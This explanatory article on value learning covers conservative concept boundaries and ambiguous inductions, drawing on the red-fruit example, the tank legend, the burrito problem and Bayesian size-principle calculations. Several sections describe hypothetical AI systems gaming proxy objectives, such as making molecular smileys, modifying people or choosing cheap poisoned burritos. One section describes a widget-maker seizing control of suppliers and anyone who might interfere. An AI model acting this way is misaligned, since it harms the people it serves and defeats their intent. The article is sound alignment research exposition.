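# Conservative concept boundaries and ambiguous inductions from examples in value learning

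## Why can correct examples teach an AI the wrong concept?

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns what people want from evidence, such as examples that people have labelled good or bad, instead of following a goal that programmers wrote by hand. The case for this approach rests partly on a comparison with vision. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video shows a cat, but programmers can train a system to recognise cats. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI), considers using training in the same way for goals. The system would learn to rate the ways the world could turn out, and the AI would then take the action that it expected to lead to the best-rated outcome.

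A set of examples never fully determines the concept it is meant to teach. Several rules can fit every label but disagree about other cases, so an AI can learn a rule that its teacher would immediately reject. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend, have proposed two responses. One is to have the AI learn a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that fits the examples and accepts as few other things as possible. The other is to have the AI notice an inductive ambiguity, where several plausible rules fit the examples but disagree on new cases, and ask a person which rule they meant.

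In this literature, a concept is the set of things a label applies to, such as all burritos that are safe to eat. A candidate concept is a rule that agrees with every label seen so far, which learning theory calls a consistent hypothesis. A false positive is something the learned rule accepts but the user would reject.

### Red fruit and red objects

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, gave an example with four labelled items. A strawberry, an apple and a cherry, all of them red, are positive, and a yellow carrot is negative. Did the teacher mean red fruits or red objects? Both answers fit all four labels. So does plain "fruit", since a carrot isn't one. New items show where the three candidates part ways:

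| New item | "Red fruit" | "Red object" | "Fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plum | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Banana | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Fire engine | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The red plum fits all three candidate concepts, "fruit", "red object" and "red fruit", so a teacher could add a thousand red plums to the training data without ruling any of them out. A label for the banana separates "fruit" from the other two, and a label for the fire engine separates "red object". If the teacher rejects both, only "red fruit" remains. If the teacher accepts both, none of the three is right, and the intended concept is perhaps "anything but carrots".

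The example contains seven items, four labelled and three unlabelled, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the remaining three, all compatible with the four known labels. Each further unlabelled item doubles that number. Agreement with the examples therefore isn't enough to determine the rule. The learner also needs some preference among rules, usually for simple ones. That preference works well enough most of the time, which is why machine learning works at all, but nothing guarantees that the simplest rule is the one the teacher had in mind. Cleaning the data wouldn't help, because every label in the example is already correct.

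### The tank story

The traditional illustration is a fable about a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs match the labels. An army wants to find tanks hidden among trees, so researchers train a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network perfectly sorts both these photographs and others held back from training, but it does no better than chance on new pictures. All the original tank photographs came from a sunny day and all those of empty woods from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

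Testing on withheld data is the standard check that a learner has found a real pattern. The learner passes here because the withheld photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so "contains a tank" and "is bright" agree on both sets.

The story almost certainly never happened. Its details vary even between papers that cite the same source. In a 1992 paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart put the tanks on the sunny day. Soares cites that paper but puts them on the cloudy day. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), cites it for a version in which the network had to tell Soviet tanks (sunny) from American ones (cloudy). Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that the Dreyfus paper calls the story a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book tells it in nearly the same words without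 that qualifier. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the fullest investigation, collects versions from several decades in which the network relied on the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. Where a version has a citation, the chain of sources ends at a recent retelling.

The tank story seems to have begun as a suggestion that was later retold as fact. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and had suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* connects this with work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that their method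 recognised tanks in aerial photographs well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no public rebuttal appeared. A 1962 report from the project also describes an image-processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the system may not have been able to make the mistake Fredkin suggested. The link between this project and the talk Fredkin heard is a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

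*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's account of a real case from his own laboratory. His group wanted to classify 54 kinds of insect. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by kind, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of which pixels influenced its output showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

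Yudkowsky was interested in what a person would do with the photographs in the fable. Someone looking through the two piles might well notice that the sender could mean tanks, sunny days, or bright pictures, and would ask which. The network had no step for noticing the ambiguity and asking about it. It learned the simplest rule that separated the piles, and brightness is a much simpler concept than tanks.

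### Smiling faces

A tank detector trained on biased data will usually make its mistakes where someone can see them, and those mistakes provide examples for correcting it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that biased data is therefore less worrying than a wrong goal, which does more harm the better a system pursues it. In value learning the two problems combine, because the system learns its goal from the biased data.

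Alignment writers often cite a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested first building relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. In the same column, Hibbard also warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

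In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re*, a message to several mailing lists, that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no such recogniser would mistake a molecular smiley for a person. He also objected that Yudkowsky had placed the Army's neural network directly after Hibbard's idea, as though the network's failure counted against it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), citing Hibbard among others, repeats the objection that reducing happiness to a count of smileys can hardly be a sign of intelligence.

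Hibbard is probably right that an accurate enough recogniser would reject literal molecular smileys. But being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle whether the difference matters to the goal. A learner that can tell a plum from a fire engine still doesn't know whether the teacher meant "red". Soares makes a related point about intelligence in general. People understand that evolution "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. A system could likewise work out what its designers intended without being motivated to act on it.

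Hibbard later conceded a different fault in his idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called the smiley-face argument moot but still maintained that it was mistaken, so Soares's footnote overstates the agreement when it reports that Hibbard had acknowledged the animatronics flaw. The fault he did concede is arguably more troubling. The modified people would be real and their satisfaction would register as real, so no improvement in telling faces from pictures would catch it.

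Soares's own account of the failure avoids the question of what might fool a recogniser. He imagines a simplified space of possible outcomes with three axes:

- the number of human-shaped objects that show what looks like positive emotion
- the average size of those objects
- their average moral worth

Nearly all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Within that region, a high count is a good measure of how well things are going. But Hibbard's goal depends only on the count, and the highest counts lie far outside the region because smaller objects take less matter to make. The matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 million figures of one milligram each. The smallest things that can mimic the outward signs of emotion have little or no moral worth, so increasing the count this way reduces both size and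 moral worth. Soares compares this with a theorem from linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The theorem states that at least one maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region.

Each patch to the goal rules out one unintended solution, and the AI moves to the nearest one still allowed. If the designers require actual humans, the AI can drug them; if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly.

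The same failure can arise even when every training example is labelled correctly. Soares imagines a training set in which real cases of happy people are rated high and real cases of pointless suffering are rated low. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, which would include animatronic dolls that say they are happy. A single doll with a low rating would have exposed the problem, but Soares finds it entirely plausible that nobody would include one because it would seem too obvious.

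### The burrito problem

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes the "burrito problem" of getting an AI to make a real burrito that a person can safely eat, rather than something that only looks like one. The trainers show the AI five burritos and five other things. What rule will it learn from these examples?

Suppose the learner gives each rule one penalty point for every condition it contains and ten for every example it gets wrong, then picks the rule with the lowest total. "A filling wrapped in a flour tortilla" gets all ten examples right, for a total of one point. "A filling wrapped in a flour tortilla, and not poisonous" also gets all ten right, but its total is two, so the learner picks the shorter rule. None of the ten examples was poisonous, so the extra condition doesn't make the rule fit them any better, and a learner that prefers simplicity drops such conditions.

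Adding a poisoned burrito as a negative example teaches the learner to exclude only that poison. If the trainers add one containing botulinum toxin, a bacterial protein that paralyses muscles, the short rule gets one example wrong and receives eleven penalty points. The rule "a filling wrapped in a flour tortilla, with no botulinum toxin" receives only two, so the learner adds the condition. That rule still accepts a burrito laced with ricin, a poison from castor beans. If the trainers add a ricin burrito too, the rule gains another condition but still accepts a burrito containing iodine-131, a particularly awkward case because iodine-131 behaves chemically like ordinary iodine and does its damage by radiation. All three poisons are alike in their effect on the person who eats them, but a learner that describes burritos by their ingredients has no short way to express that.

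How badly this goes depends on the vocabulary the learner uses to measure simplicity. If "poisonous" counts as one condition, the general rule is as simple as the specific one after one poisoned example, and simpler after examples of two different poisons. If the learner needs, say, twenty conditions to define poison, the general rule becomes the simplest only with the twenty-first separate poison. *Conservative concept boundary* is suitably tentative, saying only that "maybe" the learner won't generalise from one poison to the next. Even the general rule excludes only poison, so it would still allow a burrito full of broken glass. Trainers who rely on negative examples have to think of every way a burrito could kill someone. A conservative concept is appealing because it lets them rely partly on the positive examples instead, which contain no poison or glass whether or not anybody thought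 about either.

### Why acting on a rule is harder than classifying with it

A rule that accepts burritos containing iodine-131 would matter little if the AI only sorted burritos that people had cooked, because it might never encounter one. But an AI that makes burritos chooses which of the things its rule accepts to make.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." This happens mostly because of trade-offs. Suppose the AI's objective covers a burrito's appearance and cost but not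 how well the ingredients were washed. Washing costs money, so the search will reduce it as long as doing so saves anything, usually until there is no washing at all.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Let a rule accept 10,000 burrito designs, of which ten are false positives. If the AI picks a design at random, the chance of a bad one is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Now let it look for the cheapest design, and let the ten bad designs be the ten cheapest, since they are the ones that skimp on safety. A complete search picks a bad design every time. An incomplete search falls in between. If the AI draws some number of designs at random and takes the cheapest of those, it ends up with a bad one whenever the draw includes at least one of the ten:

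| Designs compared | Chance that the chosen design is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | about 65% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Every row uses the same rule and differs only in how thorough the search is, and a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Testing the rule on randomly chosen designs would give an error rate of one in a thousand, but the user would learn almost nothing from that about the burrito that arrives.

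The result depends on the assumption that bad designs are cheap. If cost were unrelated to safety, the cheapest design would be bad 0.1% of the time, the same as a random pick. If bad designs were the expensive ones, searching for the cheapest design would avoid them. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect bad designs to be cheap. The things people care about generally cost something to provide, so leaving one out of a design leaves more to spend on whatever the objective measures.

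Searches find such gaps in practice. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillating circuit. On physical hardware, the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. It met its objective through a property of the board that the experimenters hadn't considered.

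One might hope to escape by asking for less. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that Russell's claim isn't obviously true when the target is an ordinary value. An AI that must make as many widgets as possible gains a great deal from taking over the world. An AI that must make 15 widgets can apparently just make them. The post then shows how the trouble can return. Suppose the designers score the AI by −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that the best possible score is zero. In an uncertain world the expected score splits into two parts:

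E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can bring the second part to zero by making 15 widgets on average. The first part is the variance, which measures how much the output fluctuates around that average, and the AI can still reduce it. With a standard deviation of 2 widgets, the score is −4; with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is −0.01. Reducing the fluctuations means acquiring spare capacity, control over suppliers and, in the extreme case, control over anyone who might interfere. A modest target therefore removes the incentive to make as many widgets as possible, but still rewards extreme efforts to control the output. It is much less clear how far a real system would go to gain the last hundredth of a point.

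### How the two problems got their names

Soares discussed the tank story and the dolls under the heading "unforeseen inductions". He argued that a safe value learner must be able to identify dimensions that might matter but that its training data doesn't cover, and then ask its operators about them. He called this ambiguity identification and listed it as an open problem. Yudkowsky created the Arbital page on ambiguous inductions in April 2015. Taylor and colleagues credit the longer name, "inductive ambiguity identification", to a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists ambiguous inductions and conservatism as problems for an AI that carries out limited jobs for a user, and Taylor and colleagues included both in their 2016 list of eight research topics.

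Taylor and colleagues use a screwdriver as their example of a conservative concept. Trainers show an AI detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver, hoping for a fairly average one. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may well accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, and an AI that acts on the rule has a reason to make them because they are cheaper and easier to produce. The smallest possible concept is too narrow, since it contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The AI can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it is unable to make a screwdriver. A usable concept has to lie somewhere between the two, but Taylor and colleagues said they didn't know what counts as a reasonable one, or whether such in-between concepts are a natural kind with some principle behind them.

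## How can a rule be both simple and narrow?

Arbital uses a guessing game to show what lies between the simplest rule and a bare list of the examples. A teacher has a set of whole numbers in mind, and the learner asks about seven of them. The teacher says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Four rules fit all seven answers. If the game covers only the numbers from 1 to 100, their sizes are easy to count:

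| Rule | Numbers accepted | Arbital's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly more complicated, even more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | conservative but not simple |

Each rule accepts only numbers that the rule above it also accepts. The verdicts are judgements by eye, and they don't show how much extra complexity a narrower rule is worth. To work that out, the learner needs to measure a rule's simplicity and the size of the set it accepts in the same unit.

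### Counting both in bits

Suppose that the teacher draws the positive examples at random from the concept, with every member equally likely each time. This assumption is called strong sampling. If the concept is the odd numbers up to 100, the chance of drawing 3 is 1 in 50. If it is the odd numbers from 3 to 19, the chance is 1 in 9. For a rule h that accepts |h| things, any particular sequence of n examples has probability 1/|h|ⁿ, provided h accepts them all. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior P(h), which is how plausible the rule was before any examples arrived:

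P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × 1/|h|ⁿ

Each example favours a smaller concept over a larger one by the ratio of their sizes. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. One example favours the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 over the full set of 50 odd numbers by 50/9, or about 5.6 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 950 to 1. If the teacher had all the odd numbers in mind, it would be a strange coincidence for four random picks to land between 3 and 19.

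Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

total cost = −log₂ P(h) + n × log₂|h|

The most probable rule has the lowest total. This total can also be read as the length of a message in which the sender states the rule, using −log₂ P(h) bits, and then picks out each example from the things the rule accepts, using log₂|h| bits per example. A broad rule takes few bits to state but many bits to pick out each example.

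One reason to give a longer rule a lower prior is that a random process for writing rules would be less likely to produce it. ProbMods' *Learning as conditional inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a small program that builds arithmetic expressions by making random choices. The program produces "3" with probability 0.035 (about 4.8 bits) and "1 + 2" with probability 0.00018 (about 12.4 bits), because the longer expression requires more choices. Both expressions equal 3, so the penalty is only for length.

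For the number game, let the four rules cost 5, 12, 16 and 30 bits. These are assumptions, and only their rough order has much behind it. After the four positive examples the totals are:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for four examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 5 | 22.6 | 27.6 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 12 | 12.7 | **24.7** |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 16 | 11.2 | 27.2 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 30 | 8.0 | 38.0 |

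The odd range is the best choice when simplicity and size both count, although "odd numbers" is the simplest rule and the list is the smallest. The three negative answers don't affect this choice because all four rules reject 4, 14 and 28, but they do eliminate other rules such as "numbers below 20".

More examples favor narrower rules that fit them. The odd range takes 7 more bits to state than "odd numbers" but about 2.5 fewer bits per example, so its total is shorter from the third example on. "Primes" takes another 4 bits to state and only 0.36 fewer bits per example, because it contains 7 numbers and the odd range contains 9. Its total becomes the shorter of the two at the twelfth example, if all twelve are prime. A single 9 or 15 would rule it out. If the concept were the odd range, twelve random draws would all be prime about 5% of the time, so a learner that switched to "primes" at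 that point would occasionally be wrong.

The exact list takes the lead only at the eighteenth example, and only if the teacher keeps repeating the same four numbers. The formula avoids memorising because a list starts with a penalty for its length, which only a long run of coincidences can offset.

The winner depends on how many bits we assume it takes to state each rule. If the odd range took 15 bits instead of 12, its total would be 27.7 and "primes" would win. The winner also depends on the cap at 100. If the game ran to 1,000, "odd numbers" would have 500 members and its total would rise by 13 bits, even though the learner would have no new information about the concept. Without a cap, there are infinitely many odd numbers, so they can't all be equally likely to be drawn. There is no obvious list of possible burritos to count, so the size of that concept depends on how the learner describes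 burritos.

Tenenbaum used the formula with a much larger set of candidates, made up of 33 mathematical rules and all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers from 1 to 100. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, the formula favors "multiples of ten" over "multiples of five" by 16 to 1 and over "even numbers" by 625 to 1. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, no mathematical rule stands out and dozens of intervals have nearly the same size, so the model spreads probability over many of them. The probability that a new number fits the concept then falls with its distance from the examples.

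Tenenbaum compared his full model with an old algorithm he calls MIN, which always adopts the smallest rule that fits the examples. MIN does well when one small rule is much more probable than the others. Otherwise it is too conservative. For example, after seeing only the number 16, it accepts only 16. In his experiment, MIN matched people's judgements much less closely than the full model did.

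### Who chose the examples?

The calculation above assumed that the teacher drew the examples at random. In Arbital's game, the learner asked about seven numbers of its own choosing, and the teacher only said whether each one belonged. The computer scientist Dana Angluin calls this kind of question a membership query.

Answers to membership queries carry no information about a concept's size beyond the rules they eliminate. An honest teacher is certain to say yes to 3 whether the concept is all odd numbers or the list of four. Every rule in the table predicted all seven answers, so the answers favour none of them. No odd number above 19 came up because the learner never asked about one.

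This is weak sampling, where someone picks items without regard to the concept and labels them afterwards. The second term of the formula then disappears, so the learner prefers "odd numbers", at 5 bits, no matter how many more odd numbers it tries.

Real training sets can be of either kind. If the trainers ask a cook for good burritos and get five, they have something like a strong sample, and the absence of glass in all five is mild evidence that glass is unwelcome. They don't have a strong sample if they label as "burrito" five objects they happened to find on a table. People respond to the difference, though not reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they obey the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit.

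A learner in Arbital's game can still have a good reason to be narrow, which is that mistakes in one direction cost more. Suppose that producing a number in the concept is worth 1 point, producing one outside it loses c points, and doing nothing scores zero. The learner should then produce a number only if the odds that it belongs are better than c to 1. Under weak sampling, with the same four rule costs as before, the odds are about 120 to 1 for 21, about 2,060 to 1 for 9, and about 34 million to 1 for 7. The price of a false positive therefore decides which numbers the learner is willing to produce:

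| Points lost for a false positive | Numbers worth producing |
|---|---|
| Under about 120 | All odd numbers |
| About 120 to 2,060 | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 |
| About 2,060 to 34 million | Primes from 3 to 19 |
| Over about 34 million | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 |

The same four sets result, but for a different reason. When c is 1,000, the learner does not produce 21, even though it assigns a 99% probability to 21 being in the concept. A learner with strongly sampled examples also does not produce 21, but because it assigns a probability of only 10%.

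The two reasons for being narrow are easy to confuse, and confusing them does harm. A learner that applies the size principle to its own queries could ask about the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, get a yes each time, and calculate odds of about 39,000 to 1 in favor of nothing above 19 counting, without having tested any number above 19. It would then have no reason to ask about larger numbers. A learner that is narrow only because errors are harmful would still treat whether larger numbers count as an open question.

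### Learning without negative examples

The case for narrowness is older than alignment research. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, partly interested in how children learn to speak, asked what a learner can work out from positive examples alone. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes his model in detail. A "language" is a set of strings, so it can stand for any concept whose members have written descriptions. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples that eventually includes every member of the concept, in any order and with any repetitions. After each example, it guesses what the concept is. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the correct guess and never changes it.

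Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. Suppose the infinite set is the odd numbers, this time with no upper limit. The teacher repeats 3 until the learner guesses "only 3", which it must eventually do if it can learn every finite set. The teacher then repeats 5 until the learner guesses "only 3 and 5", and so on through 7, 9 and the rest. The whole sequence is a valid presentation of the odd numbers, but the learner never stops changing its guess. If it instead settles on "odd numbers" at some point, it will be wrong whenever the teacher had a finite set in mind and had stopped adding new numbers.

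If the learner's guess is too small, a later positive example will fall outside it and reveal the error. But if the guess contains the whole concept and more, every positive example will fall inside it, so only a negative example can correct the error. Linguists derive the subset principle from this asymmetry: when two candidate concepts fit the examples and one lies wholly inside the other, guess the smaller one.

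In 1980 Angluin identified the collections of concepts that Gold's result does not apply to. Roughly, every concept in the collection needs a finite set of telltale examples, such that no smaller concept in the collection also contains them all. Once the telltales have appeared, that concept can't be too broad a guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) says this condition lets a learner avoid over-generalising without negative examples. Among Arbital's four rules, the number 21 is a telltale for "odd numbers", 9 for the odd range, and 7 for the primes. In Gold's unlearnable collection, the infinite set has no telltales, because any finite selection from it is itself a smaller concept in the collection.

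Lange and colleagues describe a method in which the learner guesses the intersection of the candidates that still fit, meaning only the items that all of them accept. It works if each item belongs to only finitely many concepts in the collection. With Arbital's four rules, the intersection after four examples is just the list of those examples. In general, the method avoids memorising because the collection it starts with can't include a separate concept for every possible list. Simplicity here determines which rules are in the collection, and the learner chooses among them by narrowness.

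Searching for rules that are both simple and narrow has worked in at least one field, particle physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a method for finding conservation laws by proposing those that permit every reaction seen so far and rule out as many unseen ones as possible. On the known data, it gives laws equivalent to those physicists had introduced, including the conservation of charge and baryon number. The method can't just list past reactions, because a conservation law that permits certain reactions must also permit others that follow from them.

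Strong sampling, which assumes that examples are drawn at random from the concept, offers another way around the problem. Gold's teacher may present examples in any order, so a learner can't conclude anything from the fact that 21 hasn't appeared yet. If the examples are random draws, its continued absence is evidence that the rule excludes it, and the size principle measures how strong that evidence is. The learner can use this evidence in place of negative examples.

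An AI that makes things may not need to learn the whole concept, though, just as a program can write Python without knowing every valid Python program. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed Gold's question to whether a learner can eventually produce only new, valid members. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, including many for which identification fails. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) connects the result with large language models, which write novel, grammatical text after training on positive examples alone. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), the two tasks differ because a generator can stay inside some safe infinite part of the concept without finding its entire boundary, as identification requires.

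This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies only "in the limit". The learner may produce any number of invalid items before it settles down, and it has no way to detect when it has. This matters much more for a burrito-maker, whose invalid items may be poisoned, than for a learner that generates sentences. Meeting the guarantee may also reduce variety, since the learner may keep to a small part of the concept. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that generating with full breadth, in the strongest sense studied, is as hard as identification.

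### Penalising errors and penalising volume

Readers of the Arbital page asked whether all this needed a new name. One asked if a conservative concept was just what a classifier finds when it avoids false positives while staying simple. Another wrote the suggestion as a formula, which in tidied form is:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × complexity

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity matters, and a false positive counts a hundred times as much as a false negative.

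Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how it will avoid them. The training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about. The AI then doesn't have the information to work out what the user meant, so it has to stay very close to the positive examples.

Arbital's own example supports the objection. All four rules label all seven numbers correctly, so each has a false-positive rate of zero on the training data. Multiplying that rate by a hundred, or by a million, still gives zero, so only the complexity term separates the rules, and it selects "odd numbers". A heavy weight does help when the labelled positives and negatives overlap, because it moves the boundary towards the positives. But the dangerous burritos are missing from the data, so the weight doesn't penalise a rule for including them.

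The commenters' idea can work if the learner counts expected false positives on new items instead of observed ones on old items. The table above uses this expected count, and there the weight matters a great deal. But the learner must then consider several candidate concepts and assign each a probability, which an ordinary classifier trained on the formula doesn't do.

In *Open category classification*, alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed penalizing size directly. He considers a classifier that can answer "unknown", and adds a penalty based on its volume V, the share of all possible inputs to which it gives any other answer. The total loss combines this volume penalty with the errors on labelled examples and a penalty for complexity. The complexity penalty is there because the best classifier would otherwise draw a contorted region tightly around the training data.

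The parts have to be added because a classifier could bring their product to zero by calling everything unknown, as a commenter on the post noticed after first considering multiplication. Adding them also lets the classifier exclude a few odd-looking positive examples to keep its region small, a side effect Turner welcomes. If more examples like them arrive, the growing error eventually forces the boundary outwards. A strict candidate concept, by contrast, has to accept every positive example from the start.

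V is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose an image is a single grey pixel with 256 possible values, and a tree labels values of 192 and above "dog" and the rest "unknown". It accepts 64 of the 256 values, so V is 25%, which we can calculate without running any images through the tree. With more pixels, we can calculate the share of possible inputs that reach each leaf of the tree and add up the shares for the leaves that aren't labelled "unknown". The work grows with the size of the tree rather than the number of possible images.

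Neural networks have no such shortcut. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.6 million bits, so around 2 to the power of 1.6 million images are possible. A randomly sampled image almost never looks like a dog or any other recognisable object. Turner's most hopeful suggestion is to measure volume in a compressed space that another network has learned, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a first test, he also suggested comparing classifiers with and without the volume penalty on a set of inputs small enough to enumerate.

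Turner notes that V would be negligible in the total loss, and leaves open what function of V to use instead. The size principle suggests the logarithm of V, multiplied by the number of positive examples. Halving the accepted region then lowers the loss by one bit per positive example, whether the region covers half of all images or a trillionth of them. This counts as evidence for the narrower rule only under strong sampling. The rule must also be strictly required to accept every positive example, because otherwise shrinking the region toward nothing would lower the loss without limit.

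A commenter on *Ambiguity detection*, an earlier version of the proposal, asked whether it would be simpler to train the classifier on examples of "none of the above". Turner answered that such examples limit "dog" only in the directions somebody thought to include, so the concept still extends more or less indefinitely in all the others. The commenter suggested sampling widely around the known dogs and paying people to label the results. That would catch more, but the commenter admitted that it would not handle deliberately chosen counterexamples, which an AI searching for the cheapest acceptable burrito is likely to produce.

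### When a strict rule costs little

A narrow rule rejects some things the user would have liked. This matters less if those things can change to meet the rule. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies classifiers for people who can respond to the rule by changing themselves, such as students who study harder to reach a school's published cutoff.

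Suppose a student is truly qualified at a score of 60, and every student can gain up to 10 points by real study. If the school sets the cutoff at 65, qualified students between 60 and 65 study a little more and get in. Students between 55 and 60 also get in, and become qualified by studying, so nobody gets the wrong result. If the cutoff is 55, students from 45 upwards can get in with a score of 55 while still unqualified. The school can raise the cutoff to 70 without excluding anyone who was already qualified, but at 75 it excludes those between 60 and 65, who can't reach it. Sharma and Sun make the same point in their slides with a test for job applicants.

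Their measure of error includes this asymmetry. Extra work for a qualified student doesn't count as an error, and a student who could move to either a good or a bad accepted point is treated as moving to the bad one.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a learner choosing from a fixed class of rules can succeed, no matter how people can move. The class must have finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible the class is. And whenever the training data includes a negative example, there must be a least rule that fits, meaning that every other rule that fits also accepts everything it accepts. In the red-fruit example, if the only candidates are "fruit" and "red object", both fit the four labels, but each accepts things the other rejects, so there is no least rule. Adding "red fruit" to the class supplies one. The learning algorithm outputs the least rule.

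A second theorem drops the fixed class and shows that pure memorisation can work. The classifier accepts only the exact positive examples it has seen. Suppose everyone can move a distance r, and a modest number of balls of radius r/2 cover nearly all the qualified people. Any two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so if a ball contains one positive example, everyone else in the ball can reach it. With 100 balls that each hold at least 1% of the qualified people, about 760 positive examples will include at least one from every ball with 95% probability. If the labels are right, the memorising classifier has no false positives, and it gets better as people become able to move further.

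Like these students, an AI that makes burritos can choose where to end up, so a strict rule does little harm if the AI can make at least one thing the rule accepts. The AI's task is easier than the school's, because the school needs every qualified student to have a way in and the AI needs only one good burrito. Memorisation still fails for Taylor and colleagues' screwdrivers, since the AI can't reproduce any of the scans exactly. The error measure also doesn't account for lost variety, so giving a user the same burrito every day would count as perfect service.

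False positives are a bigger danger for the AI than for the school. Students can move only a limited distance, and those the rule already accepts stay where they are, whereas an AI can search everything it is able to make. Sharma and Sun consider the comparable case for people, in which anyone can move anywhere. The learner must then avoid every false positive, because every rejected person might move to it. Their theorem also lets the learner output any rule that fits when all its training examples are positive, because such data suggests that nearly everyone is already qualified and will stay put. An AI that chooses what to make doesn't stay put, so it shouldn't have that exemption.

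The most important condition is that applicants who change their scores also become qualified, as they do by studying but not by cheating. Sharma and Sun show that strictness loses its advantage when applicants cheat. If everyone can fake any score, a school that accepts even one score lets in every unqualified applicant who copies it. An AI that judges burritos by their appearance has the same problem, because it can make a poisoned burrito look exactly like one of the five good ones.

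## Should the boundary enclose appearances, objects or ways of making them?

Since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one, a rule based only on photographs has to accept both or reject both. Narrowing the rule doesn't help, because even a list of the training photographs would accept a poisoned burrito whose photograph matches one of them. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the conservative boundary around the causes of what the AI sensed, meaning the burritos that produced the images according to the AI's model of the world.

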